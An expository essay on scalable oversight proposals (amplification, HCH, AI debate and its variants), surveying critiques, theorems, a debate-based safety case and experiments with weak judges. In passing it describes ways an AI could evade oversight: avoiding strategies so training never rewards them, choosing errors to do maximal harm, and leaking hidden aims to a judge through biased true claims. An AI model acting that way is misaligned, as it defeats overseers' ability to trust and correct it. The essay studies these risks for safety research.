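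Eliezer Yudkowsky's main objection concerns amplification. He writes in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* that "not every system of locally aligned parts has globally aligned output." Good people could operate the parts of a computer by hand without making the program it runs good. He calls HCH a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after John Searle's thought experiment in which a person who speaks no Chinese produces fluent Chinese replies by following written rules.

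Yudkowsky imagines agents that each live for one day, know arithmetic in the morning and can understand algebra by evening. He asks how a large group of them could invent Hessian-free optimisation, an advanced method for training neural networks. If the group used the method, no member would understand it, so none could tell whether the group was using it for good or evil.

Christiano agrees that aligned parts don't guarantee an aligned whole, but replies that misalignment results from specific optimisation pressures. He therefore wants to start with weak agents that do no harmful optimisation, combine them in a way that adds capability without introducing harmful optimisation, and repeat. He concedes that aligned agents can jointly carry out harmful optimisation, and that amplification fails if they do. He thinks his real disagreement with Yudkowsky is about how far intellectual work can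 be divided into parts, and he hopes experiments can settle this.

Christiano's reply clarifies the goal but doesn't supply the missing step of the induction. A proof would need a definition of harmful optimisation that somebody could check in each round, and nobody has one.

They also disagree about imperfect copies. Yudkowsky accepts that an exact imitation of a decent person would be as well aligned as that person. But an assistant that people merely can't distinguish from that person could have any harmful feature they can't detect. For example, a program that solves Rubik's cubes might also use the computer's memory to transmit mobile-phone signals. Christiano, who doesn't rely on perfect imitation, hopes that a smarter overseer with some access to an agent's internal workings could find such features. However, amplification is supposed to produce that overseer, so this defence relies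 on the induction it is meant to support.

### Small pieces

The alignment researcher John Wentworth objects more generally to dividing problems into small pieces, because the smaller the pieces, the more the safety of the whole depends on how they fit together. Engineers understand every transistor in a computer and how the transistors connect, but they can't tell from this what a neural network running on the computer is doing. Similarly, a person could watch a single logic gate and confirm that it did nothing suspicious, but watching every gate this way would do almost nothing to stop a malicious program.

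Wentworth also expects persuasive mistakes to spread through HCH. Somebody far down the tree might ignore the question and send back an urgent warning for the person at the top. If the warning is convincing, each level passes it on, whether or not it is true. If only one answer in a million contained such a message, a tree of 1.1 billion people would produce about 1,100 of them, and the most persuasive would be the most likely to reach the top. This could happen even if everybody in the tree meant well.

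One reply is that human organisations fail largely because their members want different things, whereas copies of one person share the same values. Economic theory gives this some support. But Wentworth has seen plenty of coordination problems in start-ups of about 20 people who broadly shared a goal. He does think that an organisation could stay aligned if its members were capable enough to understand and steer the whole. Amplification can't easily rely on this, because it is meant to work even when no member sees the whole.

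Amplification needs a way to divide almost every question it receives. Some work divides well, as on a production line, but a single part that nobody can divide may be enough to spoil an answer.

### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a different use of human-level judgement. Two AI agents compete in a zero-sum game in which they answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The proposal assumes that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

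A small game shows why this might be true. Suppose Alice and Bob debate how many prime numbers there are from 1 to 16. The answer is six, but Alice says seven. She has to say how many are in each half of the range, and Bob then challenges one half:

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | Alice's two halves | True halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 4 + 3 | 4 + 2 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 2 + 1 | 1 + 1 |
| 9–12 | 2 | 1 + 1 | 0 + 1 |
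| 9–10 | 1 | 1 + 0 | 0 + 0 |

Alice is now committed to the claim that 9 is prime. The judge sees that 9 = 3 × 3, and Bob wins. Alice couldn't avoid this, because her counts for the two halves must add up to her total, so if the total is false, at least one of those counts is false too. If she had said six, Bob would have had nothing to challenge. For numbers up to 2ⁿ, the game takes n rounds, and the judge only has to do some addition and check one number.

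The same method works for every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. A program with m bits of memory may take up to 2ᵐ steps to solve such a problem. Alice states what the memory will contain halfway through the run, and Bob challenges either the first or the second half. They repeat this on the challenged half, and after about m rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check.

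With optimal play in a debate, a judge limited to polynomial time can settle any problem in PSPACE. Without a debate, the same judge can settle only problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to check. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) adds that the judge needs to look at only a few places in the debate, and that their number grows only logarithmically with the question's length.

However, Bob has to know which half of Alice's answer is false. To catch a lie about the primes up to 2¹⁰⁰, he may need the correct count for each half. The best counting method Irving and colleagues cite would take about 2⁵⁰ steps, or a million billion. Their theorem avoids this problem by assuming the debaters have unlimited computing power.

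### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

If computing power is limited, a dishonest debater can win with an obfuscated argument, one that contains a flaw neither debater can find. Beth Barnes described the problem in 2020, after it arose in experiments with human debaters.

One of her examples also uses prime numbers. Suppose x is the product of two secret 300-digit primes, and Alice claims that x is itself prime. A fast test shows both debaters that she is wrong, but it doesn't reveal the factors. Alice divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor of x. At least one of these claims is false, but Bob would have to factor x to know which, and nobody has published a fast way to do that on an ordinary computer. He challenges a range at random, and Alice divides it into ten again. After about 300 rounds they reach a single number that almost certainly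 isn't a factor, so Alice appears to have been right.

Alice doesn't know where the flaw is either, so cross-examining her wouldn't help. A ten-year plan for a power grid could contain a similar flaw, and in that case there might be no fast test to show that anything was wrong.

### Doubly-efficient debate

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids the problem by making Alice write out her whole argument. Bob then points to one step he considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Alice can no longer hide a flaw in a part she hasn't written yet, and Bob can find a flaw by checking each step in turn.

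Suppose a procedure can answer the question in T steps, some of which ask for a human judgement. By the theorem, an honest debater can win using about T log T computing steps, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays constant however large T is. For a procedure of a million steps, the honest debater needs about 20 million steps, ignoring constants, while a person might make just one judgement. The debaters can also question independent copies of each other, which makes it harder to give inconsistent answers.

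This version assumes that people always give the same answer to the same question. When answers vary, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require that shifting the probability of each human answer by at most δ shifts the probability of the final result by at most Kδ. The debaters then need about K²T log T steps, and the number of human judgements is proportional to K². The judge accepts a true claim at least 60% of the time and a false one at most 40% of the time, and repeating the debate widens the gap.

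The number of human answers needed is constant, but it can still be large. Even with K = 1, the published protocol requires about 20 million human answers about the disputed step, because the judge has to measure a probability very precisely. A tighter analysis might reduce this number considerably.

The theorem also requires an argument that a person could have checked in full, given enough time. So it covers plans that are too long for people to check in practice, but not insights that no human-readable argument could justify. The debaters must be able to predict human judgements accurately, and those judgements must be sound. If engineers consistently underestimate a certain danger, the debate will reproduce their mistake.

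For computations of this kind, *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) gives similarly efficient protocols that let one agent convince the judge without an opponent.

### Prover-estimator debate

Writing out every step may be impractical, so *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to dividing the argument as the debate proceeds. Alice, the prover, splits a claim into q smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, gives each one a probability of being true, but doesn't have to find the false one. Alice then picks a claim for the next round and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. Her reward is larger the further off he was, but only if she gets the direction right. After d rounds, a human judges a single simple claim.

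In the factoring example, Bob can give each of the ten claims a 90% chance of being true. Alice doesn't know which one is false, so she will probably pick a true one, and Bob's estimate for it will be off by only 10 percentage points. If she uses the same trick in the next round, his estimate will be off by about 1 percentage point. She therefore gains very little from an argument whose flaw she can't find.

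The main result concerns equilibria in which Alice commits to a strategy, Bob responds as well as he can, and neither could do noticeably better. In every such equilibrium, Alice answers more than 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly. This requires two assumptions, each of which may fail for at most a fraction ε/ρᵈ⁺¹ of the questions:

- There is a way of dividing the argument for which Alice can answer every smaller claim correctly.
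- That way of dividing it is stable. If each smaller claim has a probability of at most δ of being wrong, the conclusion is wrong with a probability of at most ρδ.

A claim that most studies support a drug has ρ = 4 if two thirds of them do. A proof that needs all of its 100 lemmas has ρ = 100, because one false lemma invalidates it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical claims in Lean and use debate for less exact ones. If Alice has no stable way to make her case, she loses even when she is right, so instability makes the method less useful but not less safe. An earlier version of the theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability, and the July 2026 version corrects the error.

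Bob's computing needs are limited in theory but can still be enormous. Ignoring constants, he may have to call Alice's strategy

q2³ᑫnd²/η² times, where η = ε/ρᵈ⁺¹

and n is the length of the question in bits. Take ten claims per round, five rounds, ρ = 2, ε = 1% and a 1,000-bit question. Alice is then right more than 95% of the time if each assumption fails at most once in 6,400 questions. But Bob may need about 10²² calls, although the whole argument has only 100,000 parts. The formula is an upper limit, and a real estimator may do well with far less, but at this size the theorem doesn't show that the method is affordable.

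### From an equilibrium to a trained agent

The theorem guarantees mostly correct answers at equilibrium, but not that training will reach an equilibrium. The proof constructs a good strategy for Bob, but nobody can run the procedure it uses because each step needs the true answers. The proof therefore shows that a good estimator of limited size exists, but not how to train one.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK's AI Security Institute, sets out what else a developer would have to show. It considers an agent that does AI research inside an AI company. The agent works in a sealed data centre for perhaps 12 hours at a time, replacing one or two weeks of human work, and then the company resets the data centre. The safety case makes four claims: training has taught the agent to play the debate game well, an agent that plays well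 gives mostly correct answers, continued training keeps the error rate low during use, and the remaining errors can't cause a catastrophe.

The claim about training has the largest gap. An agent might avoid trying certain strategies, such as an argument it doesn't want people to learn about, so that training never rewards them. Buhl and colleagues have several ideas for ruling this out but don't yet know how to do it. They also have no evidence yet that real research questions are stable, and they expect reliable human judgement to be among the hardest requirements to meet. They conclude that nobody can currently make a strong case for alignment this way.

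The claim about remaining errors restricts where the method applies. If the agent takes 10,000 actions in one session with an error rate of 0.1%, it makes ten errors. Buhl and colleagues cautiously assume that the agent chooses its errors to do as much harm as possible, so the developer has to show that no ten actions could cause a disaster. This may be possible in a sealed data centre, but it would be much harder on a power grid, where one wrong switching command can black out a region.

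Even if all four claims hold, they don't establish that the agent has good goals. In the sketch, "honesty" means giving correct answers, but there are usually many ways to argue for a correct answer. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, show that a debater can use this freedom to pursue a hidden aim while still winning. In their model, the debater passes extra information to the judge through small biases in its claims, and the total amount of this information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Similarly, a grid agent could be right about every repair but choose which true facts to mention so that the engineers come to depend on it.

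### Weak judges in experiments

In the original proposal, Irving and colleagues tested debate with a simple classifier as the judge, which had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time without a debate, and 88.9% when two agents that could see the whole image chose the pixels to support rival answers.

Later experiments used language models and people. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises work from 2023 and 2024 as finding that judges were more accurate when they heard a debate than when they questioned a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. But Buhl and colleagues point out that debate helped mainly when the debaters had information the judge lacked, such as a text the judge couldn't read. It had not yet shown the same benefit when the debaters were only better at reasoning, a case that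 matters more for overseeing a superintelligence.

The gap in ability between overseer and AI system also matters. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a 2025 study of four oversight games that measured ability with Elo ratings, as in chess. Debate succeeded most often for a given gap, but all four games succeeded less often as the system became stronger.

In the newest results, which method works better depends heavily on the strength of the judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared debate with a method in which two AI advisers try to resolve their disagreement step by step. With the weakest judge, the cooperative method did 6.3% better than debate, but with two stronger judges it did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. Weak judges apparently find it easier to check an agreement than to choose between two sophisticated arguments.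 This is a problem for debate because judges of a superintelligence would be very weak by comparison.

In one comparison in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.85% to 90.40%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.26% to 78.95%, though the drop could be due to chance (p = 0.068). Human judges benefited more reliably than weaker models. A company that replaces its human judges with cheaper AI ones, as large-scale training would probably require, could therefore lose much of the benefit of debate.

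These error rates don't refute the theorems, because these judges had to weigh arguments about a whole question, while the theorems require a judge to decide only one simple claim. But even with debate, GPT-5.2 was wrong almost one time in ten, so the guarantee would have to come from the stricter protocols, which still lack a way to train the debaters.
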